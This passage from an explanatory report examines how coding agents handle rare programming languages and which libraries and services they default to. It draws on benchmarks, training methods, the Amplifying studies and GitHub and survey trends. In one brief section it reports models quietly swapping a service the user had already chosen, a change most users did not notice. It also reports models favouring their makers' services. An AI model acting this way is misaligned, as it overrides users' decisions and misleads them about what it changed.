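Other results do not fit a ranking of languages. The two engines in C, one of the fastest languages, scored about 1,400, below one of the Ruby engines at 1,750. Translating the Java engine into Rust cost $472, about as much as the most expensive COBOL engine, while an engine in the proof language Rocq cost $1.49. Two independent Java engines were almost 600 points apart. Because there were at most a few engines per language and no fixed budget, Acher and Jézéquel rightly decline to draw causal conclusions. The experiment does show that the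 agents could produce a working program of some size in a language with almost no examples to copy.

The agents often used Python while working in other languages. One of the Brainfuck engines kept part of its logic in Python, and early drafts of an engine meant to be in CSS, a language for styling web pages, called a Python chess library. Wu and colleagues saw a milder form of this with GPT-5.5, which tried out ideas in Python before writing the OCaml on 27% of the OCaml problems.

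In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested agents on 80 simple tasks in each of four deliberately impractical languages. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87%, largely by writing Python programs that generated the required code. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited such generators, the number of Brainfuck tasks solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus. JavaScript and Rust generators worked nearly as well as Python ones, so the agents needed a familiar language but not Python in particular.

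Writing a Python program to generate the code is a clever solution for a contest or a joke language. It would be awkward for a company that maintains its software in Erlang, because its engineers would have to read and repair the generated code or maintain the generator as well. Agents probably have little reason to do this in Erlang, which is far easier to write directly than Brainfuck, but none of these studies tested it.

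### Turning Python into training examples

Developers can also improve the model itself, but training it more on existing code does little. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which repeating rare languages more often in training brought small gains, and further training on the same public code brought almost none. Little code exists in these languages. The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, covers 619 languages, but ten of them account for over 90% of it. It holds around 200 gigabytes of Python but only about 2 gigabytes each of Julia and Fortran.

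*Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (2023), by Federico Cassano and colleagues, describes a way to make new examples, MultiPL-T:

1. Collect self-contained Python functions with tests that check them.
2. Have an LLM translate each function into the rare language, with 50 or 100 attempts, since most will be wrong.
3. Translate the tests with an ordinary program, which does not make an LLM's mistakes.
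4. Run the translated functions and keep only those that pass.
5. Train the LLM further on the functions that remain.

Cassano and colleagues trained models on Python functions translated into Racket, OCaml, Lua, R and Julia, and these models were the best available at the time in all five languages. About 30% of the Python functions yielded a working translation, and the method discarded the rest. Each new language also needed its own program for translating the tests, which could handle only simple kinds of data. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues add that the translated code can be unidiomatic, because the natural way to represent data in a language may not match Python's. A model that learns Racket from translated Python may write it in a Python style. This would help keep the language in use but make the code written in it less distinctive.

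Agnostics trains LLMs to write less common programming languages without translating code from other languages. An LLM first rewrites each exercise so that the program reads text and prints text, which makes the same tests valid in any language. A configuration file of a few lines specifies how to install the language and run a program. The model being trained then writes 32 answers to each of 5,369 contest problems. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and training makes the kinds of answers that earned a reward more likely. Adding OCaml and Fortran took about an hour each.

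| Language | Qwen3 8B before training | Qwen3 8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% | 25% |
| Julia | 9% | 25% |
| R | 9% | 19% |
| Fortran | 0% | 17% |
| OCaml | 0% | 7% |

(Share of new contest problems solved at the first attempt. Each language has its own trained copy of the model.)

This small model ended up scoring higher than the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 in Fortran and about the same in OCaml. In a sample from an even smaller version, Qwen3 4B, the share of OCaml programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%. Scores in other languages did not drop.

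The method can work even when a model rarely succeeds at first. Before training, Qwen3 4B solved the Fortran training problems 0.09% of the time, which would have left a translate-and-filter approach with 158 usable programs. Over the whole training run, the model produced 11,400 usable programs, because each success made the next more likely. The final scores are still low, with only 17% of problems solved in Fortran, and training on these problems did not improve two smaller models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B.

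### Manuals and error messages

Retraining an LLM requires access to the model and a lot of computing power. Programmers who use an LLM through a paid service can instead change its input. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes several ways to do this with GPT-5 and Idris, a research language with an unusually strict type system. In one, the system searches Idris's reference manual for passages relevant to an exercise and adds them to the prompt. In another, GPT-5 receives a list of its earlier errors and how to avoid them. In a third, the system compiles each program, sends GPT-5 the compiler's exact messages and asks for a corrected version.

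In *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark, giving models feedback after a failed attempt raised the share of problems they solved by about five percentage points on average, a rough estimate of how much the compiler helps. Rust gained most because many of the first attempts had failed to compile. Adding a worked example to the prompt helped much less.

Sharma and colleagues summarised the strongest agents' strategy for Brainfuck and gave the summary to weaker agents, but it helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of 80 tasks with or without it, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. When the researchers also supplied a small library of working helper code, without any solutions, Sonnet solved 64 tasks and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7. Allowing more test runs also improved Opus's results but left Haiku near the bottom.

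This suggests that well-made libraries and clear compiler errors may do more for a small language's community than another tutorial. But Brainfuck is an extreme case, because knowing its eight commands is of little help without tools for building on them, whereas an Erlang programmer's manual explains features that an LLM might be able to use at once.

### Whether the gap is temporary

The best argument that the gap will close is that it has narrowed quickly. The models in Gu and colleagues' test were released between July 2024 and June 2025 and worked without tools. Among the 2026 agents, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 solved at least 97% of their contest problems in OCaml. GLM-5.2's weights are free to download, so the improvement isn't confined to one company's most expensive product. Compilers and tests are useful in every language, and Agnostics shows that extra training can start with hardly any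 code.

A gap could persist for several reasons. Smaller and cheaper models still do worse in less common languages. Gemma, which can run on a programmer's own machine, solved 84% of the problems in Python and 62% in OCaml. Wu and colleagues' agents could also check their work unusually easily because every test was visible. In real projects, tests are often incomplete, and a program that compiles may still be wrong in ways that a programmer new to the language would miss.

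It is also unclear how well LLMs work on large existing programs in less common languages, because benchmarks that have agents fix bugs in real repositories, such as Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-bench Multilingual, cover only widely used languages. An agent that can solve a contest problem in Erlang may still do badly on a ten-year-old Erlang telephone system with many processes and local conventions. New languages also start with no public code, so even if the performance gap closes for OCaml, it can reappear for a newer language.

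Even a lasting gap may not change which languages people use. Wu and colleagues spent about $100 on 400 sessions with GPT-5.5, or 25 cents each, so a 30% surcharge would add about eight cents per problem. Few programmers would abandon OCaml over that, and even a company that runs agents all day could find the extra cost small compared with that of retraining its staff. A programmer starting from scratch has a much better reason to switch to Python if a weaker model repeatedly fails to get the same Erlang program to compile.

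## Which libraries and services coding agents install

After settling on a language, a coding agent still has to decide which libraries and services to use. An online shop, for example, needs a database, a way to take payments and a place to run. For each, the agent can install a library, connect to another company's service or write the code itself. If the request names no product, the agent makes these choices by default too. They are easier to overlook than the choice of language because one program can depend on dozens of libraries.

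### What Claude Code picked

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, open-ended requests such as "add user authentication". The requests covered 20 categories of tool, with five wordings for each, and none named a product. Claude Code worked in four new projects: a web application built with Next.js, a Python data service, a browser-based invoicing app, and a command-line tool. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) answered every suitable request three times, giving 2,430 responses. Another copy of Claude Code read each response and found a main recommendation in 2,073 of them.

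In some categories, agents almost always picked the same tool. GitHub Actions, which runs a project's tests and releases automatically, received 94% of the picks in its category. The payment service Stripe received 91%, and shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made buttons, forms and menus, received 90%. In other categories, the picks were spread across more tools. The effective number of options, calculated from squared shares, was 1.1 for automated testing and release but between five and six for background jobs, although the background jobs figure pools Python and JavaScript tools that cannot replace one another.

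A high share alone doesn't show bias, because nobody gave the same requests to human programmers for comparison. GitHub Actions, for example, is an obvious choice for a project already on GitHub. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot tell whether agents chose a tool for its quality or because it appeared often in the training data. They also counted recommendations, and some answers only proposed a change and asked for permission, so agents did not always install the tools they picked.

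Claude Code's defaults were concentrated, but often on fairly recent tools, so they did not simply follow popularity. Redux, a long-established library for managing an application's state, received none of the 88 picks in its category, while the newer Zustand received 57. The testing tool Jest received 7 picks, while Vitest, a newer alternative, received 101. By contrast, the older models that Twist and colleagues tested mostly stayed with older libraries.

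Ong and Vikati work at Amplifying, a company that measures how often coding agents choose its clients' products and tests ways to increase that rate. The company benefits if toolmakers believe that agents now decide who wins customers. In its February report, Amplifying warns them that a product the agent skips is "invisible to a growing share of new projects", but the study did not measure this. Amplifying's interest gives more reason to doubt its claims about how much the agents' picks matter than to doubt the picks themselves, because it published the prompts and raw responses.

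### Code written from scratch

Claude Code's most common single choice was to write its own solution instead of using a product. It did this in 252 cases, or 12% of the picks, spread over 12 of the 20 categories. The study's figures show custom code as the top pick in only three of those categories: feature flags, which switch parts of a program on and off (69%), user login (48%) and real-time updates (21%). Ong later wrote in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that it was the top pick in all 12. When Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the custom results by hand, about 80% were genuine and the rest ambiguous.

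In July 2026, Amplifying repeated the test on Fable 5, then the most powerful publicly available Claude model. *What Fable Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reports that custom code made up 21.4% of Fable 5's picks, up from 11% for Sonnet 4.5. It made up 20.5% of picks by Opus 4.8, whose training data also ran to January 2026.

| Category | Top pick, February 2026 | Top pick, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
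| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions 94% | GitHub Actions 100% |
| Payments | Stripe 91% | Stripe 100% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui 90% | shadcn/ui 52% |
| Managing an application's state | Zustand 65% | TanStack Query 53% |
| Caching (storing results for reuse) | Redis 42% | Custom code 57% |
| User login | Custom code 48% | Custom code 64% |
| Feature flags | Custom code 69% | Custom code 71% |

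(The February figures pool three models. The July figures are for Fable 5 alone.)

Fable 5 often had a sensible reason to write its own code. In the Python project, it cached results in the program's memory, on the grounds that this was enough for a single-process program. It named Redis as a later replacement for all 16 of its hand-written caches, and named some product to adopt later for about a third of all its custom solutions. In the invoicing app, it wrote its own login because the service Supabase requires an account that only a person can create.

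Custom code has mixed effects on diversity. When agents write their own code, they choose market leaders such as Redis less often. But this can hurt small libraries more, because an agent can replace a small library in minutes but not Stripe's ability to move money. Caches that the same model writes for different projects may also be very similar, and if they share a mistake, there is no shared library in which to fix it. None of the Amplifying studies compared the custom code across projects.

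### Agents in existing projects

Agents often work on projects whose developers have already chosen the libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five coding agents made to 1,832 public GitHub projects in TypeScript or JavaScript, Python, Go and C#. Only 1.3% added a new dependency, meaning a library the project did not already list. Agents therefore have far fewer chances to introduce a default library than the tests on empty projects suggest.

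The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries in total, whereas each model in the earlier tests by Twist and colleagues used fewer than 40. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents use a wider range of libraries when they have the context of a real project. But much of the variety probably comes from the projects themselves, since an agent editing a program that uses an obscure library has to import that library. The count also doesn't measure how evenly the agents used the libraries.

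The new dependencies are better evidence of the agents' own choices, though people may have asked for some of them. The most common addition was requests, a library for fetching web pages and data, which appeared in 24 of the 200 Python pull requests that added any dependencies. The additions were much less concentrated than the picks in Amplifying's narrow categories, partly because the projects needed different things. Project maintainers merged 66% of these 200 pull requests, compared with 76% of all the Python ones, so some of the additions never took effect.

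### Favouring particular companies

A model's default choice of service can also direct customers to a particular company. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven LLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 30 kinds of task that need an outside service or library. For speech recognition, more than 78% of the generated programs used Google. For cloud hosting, over 30% used Amazon, which had 32% of the market, and 2% used Microsoft Azure, which had 23%.

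Zhang and colleagues conclude that popularity alone cannot explain the bias. The comparison is rough because market shares measure sales, while LLMs learn largely from public code. Companies may use Azure in private code that never reaches the training data. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", an odd way to request a cloud host. Still, Azure could lose customers if an LLM recommends it this rarely, whatever the cause.

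The models sometimes replaced a service that the user had already chosen. When asked to translate, debug or extend a program, they switched it to another provider in 2% of responses. Debugging and translation were the most affected. In a small study, 87% of participants did not notice such changes.

Many LLM developers also sell cloud services, so a model's default choice can favour its maker. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured this with 20 Python tasks that several companies' services could perform. They compared ten models with ties to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba against three controls from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no such ties. If a Google model chose Google 60% of the time and the controls did so 40% of the time, the bias would be 20 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' rate removes much of the preference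 any model would have for a popular service.

Six of the ten models significantly favoured their own side when they wrote a single piece of code. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias, at 18.8 points, and this rose to 39.2 points when it worked as an agent building a ten-file project. All seven models tested as agents showed some bias towards their own side. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it also used Google about 90% of the time in later files for unrelated tasks such as translation. Some of this is reasonable, since one supplier means one account and one bill, but in four of five comparisons the models stuck with their own side's services much more than the controls did.

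Catal and colleagues did not test why this happens. A company's own documentation may simply be plentiful in its model's training data. Amplifying found similar gaps between Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) reports that Codex recommended Statsig, a feature-flag service OpenAI had acquired, in 27% of answers on feature flags, while Claude Code never did. Claude Code recommended Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that Anthropic had acquired, in 63% of the relevant answers, compared with 13% for Codex.

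This kind of favouritism steers users of different LLMs towards different companies. It would concentrate the market only if most programmers used the same company's models, or if the favoured companies were already the largest. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are all large, so smaller cloud providers without their own models could lose the most.

### The same questions in English and Chinese

The spread of Chinese LLMs might increase diversity if each country's models favoured its own products. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, tested for such a preference in July 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5 and two models from Beijing companies, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Each model ran in its maker's own coding agent and answered the same 60 questions in English and Chinese, across five projects and in two full runs. All 12 product categories had a serious Chinese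 alternative to the usual Western product.

For questions in English, the model's country of origin made little difference to its picks. Products aimed mainly at the Chinese market made up 0.7% of Sonnet 5's picks, 0.9% of Kimi's and 1.8% of GLM's. Kimi gave the same top pick as Sonnet 5 on 63% of the questions, about as often as it agreed with GLM (62%). Kimi most often recommended Claude when asked which company's LLM to build on.

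The language of the question made much more difference:

| Model | Answers recommending a China-market product, English | The same, Chinese | Top pick changed between languages | Top pick changed between two identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 23.9% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1% | 32.5% | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.7% | 49.3% | 60.9% | 34.9% |

The last column is needed because the models' top picks also changed when the prompt stayed the same. Allowing for this, translation altered the top pick in roughly 10% of cases for Sonnet 5, 18% for Kimi and 26% for GLM. Country of origin therefore mattered mainly when the question was in Chinese.

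The answers in Chinese usually added Chinese products without dropping Western ones, and Western products still made up 63 to 76% of the picks. Many answers gave separate advice for users inside and outside China. The biggest shifts were in text messages, payments and maps, where some Western services do not work properly in China. Vercel stayed the top choice for hosting in both languages, and no model recommended a China-market search product in either. All three models picked TiDB, a database from a Chinese-founded company with customers worldwide, in all 48 answers to two questions about distributed databases.

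Sonnet 5 recommended Anthropic's models in all 60 of its answers about which LLM to use. Kimi and GLM never recommended their makers' models in English, but did so in about half of their Chinese answers. Each model ran in its maker's agent, so some of this could come from the agent's instructions rather than the model.

The questions never mentioned China, and all requests came from American internet addresses, so the models presumably treated Chinese as a clue to where the program's users were. That guess is often right, but a developer in Shenzhen who writes prompts in English may never hear of the local products, whichever of the three models they use. The test is limited because the Chinese prompts were Amplifying's own translations, not native speakers' questions, and each category had only 10 to 30 answers per model and language.

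### Why a new library starts behind

An LLM cannot recommend from memory a library released after its training cut-off, the date at which its training data end. If a library was released shortly before the cut-off, the data contain few examples of it but thousands of tutorials and programs that use its older rival.

Amplifying's February study provides limited evidence that newer models escape this problem. For connecting a JavaScript program to its database, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, from 2019, in 79% of cases, while Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, from 2022. Ong and Vikati called this a recency gradient and linked it to newer training data. But their July report lists an August 2025 cut-off for both models, so a later cut-off cannot explain the difference. Anthropic may have changed the mix of training data or the later tuning. Drizzle was also about three years old by then, so its success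 is weak evidence about the chances of a library released last month.

Developers of LLMs could try to correct the bias towards popular libraries directly. Di Sipio, Di Rocco and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs*, asked three small Llama models to suggest further libraries for existing Java projects. They tried several remedies:

1. They told the model to avoid popular libraries and, in most versions, showed it example projects.
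2. They lowered the ranking of popular libraries with a score of 1/(popularity + 1), so a library with 9 uses would score 0.1 and one with 99 uses 0.01.
3. They trained the model further on data about libraries.

Across all projects, the simplest version recommended only 26% of the libraries in the catalogue. Combining the remedies raised this to 55%, but the models still missed most of the libraries the projects used. Di Sipio and colleagues conclude that the remedies widen the range of recommendations but do not remove the bias. Their accuracy measure may undervalue unfamiliar suggestions, because it counts a useful library as a mistake if the project's developers had never heard of it. The models are also much weaker than those in current coding agents.

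### What can change the pick

Agents that search the web can find libraries that are missing from their training data. Pinggy, a software company, summarises a study by Armature in which Codex searched the web in 94% of sessions, Cursor in 67% and Claude Code in about 30%. The picks were still concentrated. The agents chose Stripe nine times in ten for payments and Neon 66% of the time for databases. Codex often limited its search to a single website, which helps an agent check a product it already has in mind but is less useful for discovering one it has never seen. Comparing the agents cannot isolate the effect of search because they also run different models.

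Toolmakers also write documentation for agents. Some publish a file that guides LLMs through their website, or sets of instructions that a programmer can install in the agent. Ong suggests that such material helps explain Stripe's dominance but does not test this, and Stripe was also very common in older code. In a related experiment, Catal and colleagues added a list of comparable services from official documentation to the prompt. This did not consistently reduce the models' bias towards their makers' services, but leaving the maker's own service off the list greatly reduced its use.

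Developers can influence these choices more directly through project instruction files. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md and other agents read AGENTS.md, where a line such as "Use Zustand for state" can settle a choice in advance. Ong cites one engineer's estimate that a good file cut unsuitable design suggestions by about 70%. Zhang and colleagues provide firmer evidence that explicit instructions work. They used a set of prompts that included many known to make the model replace a named service. Telling the model to keep the service cut unwanted replacements from about 30% to 10% of responses, while asking it to be fair and objective did not help.

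An instruction file can therefore protect a small library that a team already uses, and a template that many projects copy could spread such a library further. But someone has to know about the library to name it in the file.

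## What developers use now that coding assistants are common

An LLM's default choices change the mix of programming languages only if people accept them, which is the adoption step of the loop. Programmers have had some time to do so. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys developers every year. According to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. In the 2026 survey, 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents used them every day. If LLMs were quickly pushing programmers towards a few languages, some sign should be visible by now.

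### GitHub's figures for 2025

*Octoverse* (2025), GitHub's yearly report on activity on its site, ranked TypeScript first by number of contributors in August 2025, ahead of Python and JavaScript for the first time. TypeScript extends JavaScript by letting programmers declare what kind of data each variable holds. It led Python narrowly, by about 42,000 contributors out of 2.6 million.

| Language | Contributors, August 2024 | Contributors, August 2025 | Growth | New repositories, September 2024 to August 2025 | Growth in new repositories |
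|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 1.58 million | 2.64 million | 67% | 5.4 million | 78% |
| Python | 1.74 million | 2.59 million | 49% | 9.3 million | 53% |
| JavaScript | 1.72 million | 2.15 million | 25% | 9.3 million | 15% |
| C# | 0.62 million | 0.75 million | 22% | 1.5 million | 11% |
| Java | 0.84 million | 1.02 million | 21% | 3.5 million | 9% |
| C++ | – | – | – | 1.7 million | 12% |

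(The contributor counts follow from the gains and growth rates that GitHub reports. The last column compares January to August of 2025 with the same months of 2024.)

More than 36 million people joined GitHub during the year, increasing its membership by about a quarter. JavaScript, C# and Java therefore gained contributors about as fast as GitHub grew, while TypeScript and Python grew much faster. Among the five languages with contributor counts, the effective number of languages, exp(H), fell from about 4.6 to 4.5, a small loss of diversity. The calculation leaves out smaller languages, so it can't show how their use changed.

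These counts also don't allow a comparison with the years before ChatGPT, because they begin in August 2024, when most programmers in Stack Overflow's survey already used AI tools.

GitHub reports that the six languages in the table accounted for nearly 80% of new repositories. That percentage must cover only some repositories, presumably those with recognisable code, since the six languages add up to about 31 million and GitHub counted 121 million new repositories in all. As a rough comparison, the six leading languages on SourceForge in the 2000s had 75% of the projects, and four of them are also among GitHub's six.

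The effective number of languages, calculated from squared shares, is between six and seven for GitHub's new repositories, compared with eight or nine in the earlier SourceForge count. Programming therefore looks somewhat more concentrated than it was. But GitHub also holds millions of students' exercises, which could account for the difference, and most of the years between the two counts came before ChatGPT. Among the six leading languages, the effective number barely changed in the latest year. Growth in Python and TypeScript mostly reduced JavaScript's lead, so the shares at the top became more even.

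### The "convenience loop"

GitHub attributes part of this shift to AI. Andrea Griffiths, a developer advocate at GitHub, describes a "convenience loop" in *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*. A programmer finds that a task goes smoothly in some language with an AI assistant, remembers this, and picks the same language next time. When millions of people do this, the language gains users. Nearly 80% of new GitHub members try Copilot, the company's coding assistant, within their first week, so many of them are already using an LLM when they learn which languages feel easy.

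Griffiths argues that this favours typed languages, in which a tool can check the kinds of data before the program runs. If a programmer declares that a variable holds text, TypeScript's checker rejects any line that divides it by two. Ordinary JavaScript would run the line and produce a meaningless result. An LLM writing TypeScript has fewer valid ways to continue, and an agent that makes a mistake gets an error message it can act on. Griffiths adds that code can pass these checks and still do the wrong thing.

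The argument is plausible for TypeScript but fits the other languages badly. Python doesn't require declared types, yet the number of new Python repositories grew by 53%, compared with 9 to 12% for Java, C# and C++, which are all typed. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents also typically used fewer tokens in Python than in typed languages, although type checking is probably more useful in a large program with few tests.

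Differences in how well LLMs write each language don't explain the growth either. In Gu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3's scores in Python, Java, C++ and JavaScript were within about four percentage points of each other, but new repositories in these languages grew at very different rates.

GitHub offers reasons for TypeScript's rise that have little to do with LLMs. Nearly every major framework for building web pages now sets up new projects in TypeScript, and programmers had been moving from JavaScript to TypeScript for a decade. Some activity previously counted as JavaScript was actually TypeScript, because programmers convert TypeScript into JavaScript before running it. The frameworks' defaults would have raised TypeScript's numbers even without coding assistants, but assistants may have added to the effect, since a project that an LLM starts with a standard framework will be in TypeScript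 by default.

Python's role as the usual language for building AI software explains only part of its growth. GitHub counted about 582,000 new Python repositories tagged as AI projects, or 6% of all new Python repositories, although many AI projects may be untagged. A wave of beginners would also favour Python, which is a common first language, as would LLMs' tendency to choose Python when the user doesn't specify a language. These last two explanations are hard to separate because beginners are the most likely not to specify one.

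Griffiths also cites the growth of shell scripts, short programs that run a sequence of commands. "We didn't suddenly love Bash," she writes of the most common shell language, arguing that AI removed the tedium of writing it. The growth she cites is a 324% rise among AI-tagged repositories, which are projects about AI that people may or may not have written with AI. It also started from a low base, rising from roughly 2,000 repositories to 9,000, while Python added nearly 200,000. GitHub's more ordinary explanation in the *Octoverse* is that teams building AI products write scripts to test models, prepare data and release software.

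GitHub sells Copilot, so it benefits when programmers think they should choose technologies that an assistant handles well. Griffiths gives readers this advice directly and recommends a Copilot dashboard for tracking usage. She claims in her title that the data prove the point, but the *Octoverse* reports only correlations between the spread of AI tools and changes in language preferences.

### Rankings from outside GitHub

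Other measures show much less change. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. JavaScript came first, used by 62% of respondents, followed by SQL (a language for querying databases), HTML/CSS and Python at 58% each. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that the top ten was mostly the same as the year before. Rust rose to 12th place.

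Survey respondents can name several languages, so the percentages add up to far more than 100. A programmer who starts using Python with an assistant and keeps using Ruby raises Python's figure without lowering Ruby's. The survey is therefore good at detecting when people abandon a language but poor at detecting when they use it for less of their work. Its respondents also still follow Stack Overflow, so the survey may miss many people who learned to program with a chatbot.

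The analyst firm RedMonk has ranked programming languages since the early 2010s by combining counts of GitHub pull requests and Stack Overflow questions. In its January 2026 ranking, published in April, RedMonk (2026) expected coding assistants to have some effect, because they make familiarity with a language less important and reflect the biases in their training data, but it found no such effect in the data so far. The top 20 hardly changed. JavaScript, Python and Java kept the first three places, and C# rose one place to tie with PHP for fourth.

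RedMonk's ranking would be slow to show a change because it uses each language's accumulated history. A language with fifteen years of pull requests will keep ranking high long after new projects stop using it. RedMonk also notes that it had little data from after late November 2025, when it thinks coding agents became markedly better.

Both sources for RedMonk's language rankings are deteriorating. Questions on Stack Overflow have become scarce, and the GitHub data showed an unexpected fall in pull requests in the second half of 2025, although GitHub reported growth in that period. RedMonk suggests that the archive it uses may be missing data, or that programmers are making a smaller share of their code public.

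*GitHub Language Trends*, an independent project that counts activity from the same archive, describes a change that may have contributed. In October 2025, GitHub stopped including a repository's language in its public record of events. *GitHub Language Trends* now looks up the languages in each repository and divides the activity among them in proportion to the amount of code in each. The old record named only a repository's main language, so Shell, HTML and CSS look more popular from that month on, even if programmers' habits have not changed.

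A third ranking, the TIOBE index, is based on search engine activity and moves too erratically to settle the question. Slashdot's *Python Stays #1, R Rises in Popularity, Says TIOBE* (2026) reports that Go fell from 7th in May 2025 to 16th a year later. *Indice TIOBE de novembre 2026* (2026) puts it back in the top ten by November, but companies' use of Go would not have changed that quickly. Rust rose from 15th in May to 12th in June, when *TIOBE Index June 2026* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Python had slipped below 19%. Rust then entered the top ten and left it again in November.

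Slashdot's *Programming Language Popularity Increases for R, Julia, and Rust (but Not Go)* (2026) describes a largely stable top ten in October, with Julia, a scientific computing language that has little public code, back in the top 20. A strong trend towards Python would probably have shown up even in a noisy index.

### Code that agents write

A different problem with the newest figures is that activity on GitHub no longer measures only what people do. GitHub published *Octoverse* (2026) on October 28. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports from it that over 40% of pull requests in September began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. The September total was 110 million, about six times March's.

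These numbers imply that other pull requests also increased, from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. Agents probably wrote some of those too, since GitHub can't detect every agent and describes its figure as a minimum.

Language rankings can now differ depending on whether they count contributors or pull requests. Suppose one developer has agents open fifty pull requests in TypeScript in a week, while ten colleagues open one each in Elixir. Elixir leads by ten to one in contributors, but TypeScript leads by fifty to ten in pull requests. Agents could therefore make activity more concentrated in a few languages without anyone changing the language they know.

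Repositories differ greatly in how much agents do. Among those created in 2026, repositories with a configuration file for agents had, on average, eight times as many commits (saved changes) as those without. GitHub calls this a correlation, and busy projects may be more likely to set up agents.

*GitHub Language Trends* tries to count only people. It removes known automated accounts, including Copilot's, and any account with more than 1,000 recorded events in a month. This probably removes some agents but would miss one that works under its user's own name.

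Code from people and code from agents can both end up in training data, so for the next step of the loop, who wrote the code matters less than whether it is public. In 2025, 81.5% of contributions on GitHub went to private repositories, which LLM developers generally can't collect. If a growing share of code is private, as RedMonk guesses, the public code that models learn from could become less typical of what programmers use.

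### Separating cause from coincidence

None of these figures can show what programmers would have used without LLMs. TypeScript and coding assistants became popular in the same years, but so did frameworks that start projects in TypeScript. Assistant users also differ from non-users. GitHub found that repositories where Copilot's agent had opened a pull request tended to be older, larger and more popular than a random sample, so comparing the languages in the two groups would partly compare established projects with small ones.

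Comparing languages that LLMs write well with ones they write badly could help identify the cause. If two languages were growing at the same rate before 2022 and only the badly supported one then fell behind, poor LLM support would be a likely reason. But LLMs write a language badly largely because it has few users, so the badly supported languages may have been heading for decline anyway.

A better test would follow one language as coding assistants suddenly improve at it. Agents went from weak to nearly perfect on OCaml contest problems within about a year. If poor support had been keeping people away, more new OCaml projects should have started afterwards.

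Researchers could also compare countries, because some of the leading assistants are not available everywhere. GitHub's Innovation Graph ranks languages by number of developers in each country every quarter, so a researcher could check whether Python gained more where programmers had easy access to ChatGPT. Programmers can get around restrictions, which would make a real effect look smaller.

An experiment would give more convincing evidence about how assistants affect language choice. GitHub invites researchers to run trials of its agent within repositories, including "stepped-wedge" trials, in which every group gets the tool but in a random order. That design suits questions about speed and quality, but it would reveal little about language choice because an existing repository already has a language. Researchers would instead have to randomly assign assistants to people about to start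 new projects. It would be hard to find a group without an assistant, since most newcomers to GitHub use Copilot in their first week.

An easier option is to repeat Meyerovich and Rabkin's 2012 survey, adding "the assistant works well in it" and "the assistant picked it" to the possible reasons for choosing a language. This would at least show how often programmers think that LLMs influence their choice. It would miss cases where they don't notice the influence, which may be common among people who never tell the assistant which language to use.

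### Fewer public questions

Assistants can affect small languages even if nobody switches to a different language. Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, and the answers became training data for LLMs. Now many ask an LLM directly. In the 2026 survey, 83% of respondents looked for answers by searching online and 70% by asking AI. 64% said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions. Slashdot's *RedMonk Ranks Top Programming Languages Over Time* quotes RedMonk's research director, who writes that the site's decline began before coding assistants but that use fell dramatically after 2023, once ChatGPT was widely available.

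Asking chatbots instead of public forums could hurt new and rare tools most. Python has well over a decade of answered questions, which remain online and in training data. A language that became popular after 2023 will never build up such an archive. If a programmer spends an hour with a chatbot fixing an obscure error in Zig, a young language for systems programming, the solution stays in a private chat, and neither the next person with the same error nor the next LLM can learn from it.

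One possible sign of this is that RedMonk ranks Zig 58th by activity on GitHub but 83rd by questions on Stack Overflow. RedMonk thinks Stack Overflow's decline probably affects growing languages like Zig more than others. But people may also discuss Zig elsewhere, a problem that RedMonk acknowledges for languages such as Mathematica, and LLM developers could still collect those discussions.

The loss of training examples may also matter less than the fall in questions suggests. If most of the missing questions are simple, LLMs are losing examples of problems they can already solve. Some respondents (16%) visited Stack Overflow more often, to check the sources of AI answers. Training methods like Agnostics also depend less on written answers. They can teach an LLM to write code that works, but not which of three Zig libraries has a memory leak on Windows, which people usually learn from someone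 who ran into it.

Stack Overflow also has a financial interest in this question, because it sells its archive to companies that build AI, and the archive becomes more valuable as good human answers become scarcer.

### A spiral of decline or a wider choice

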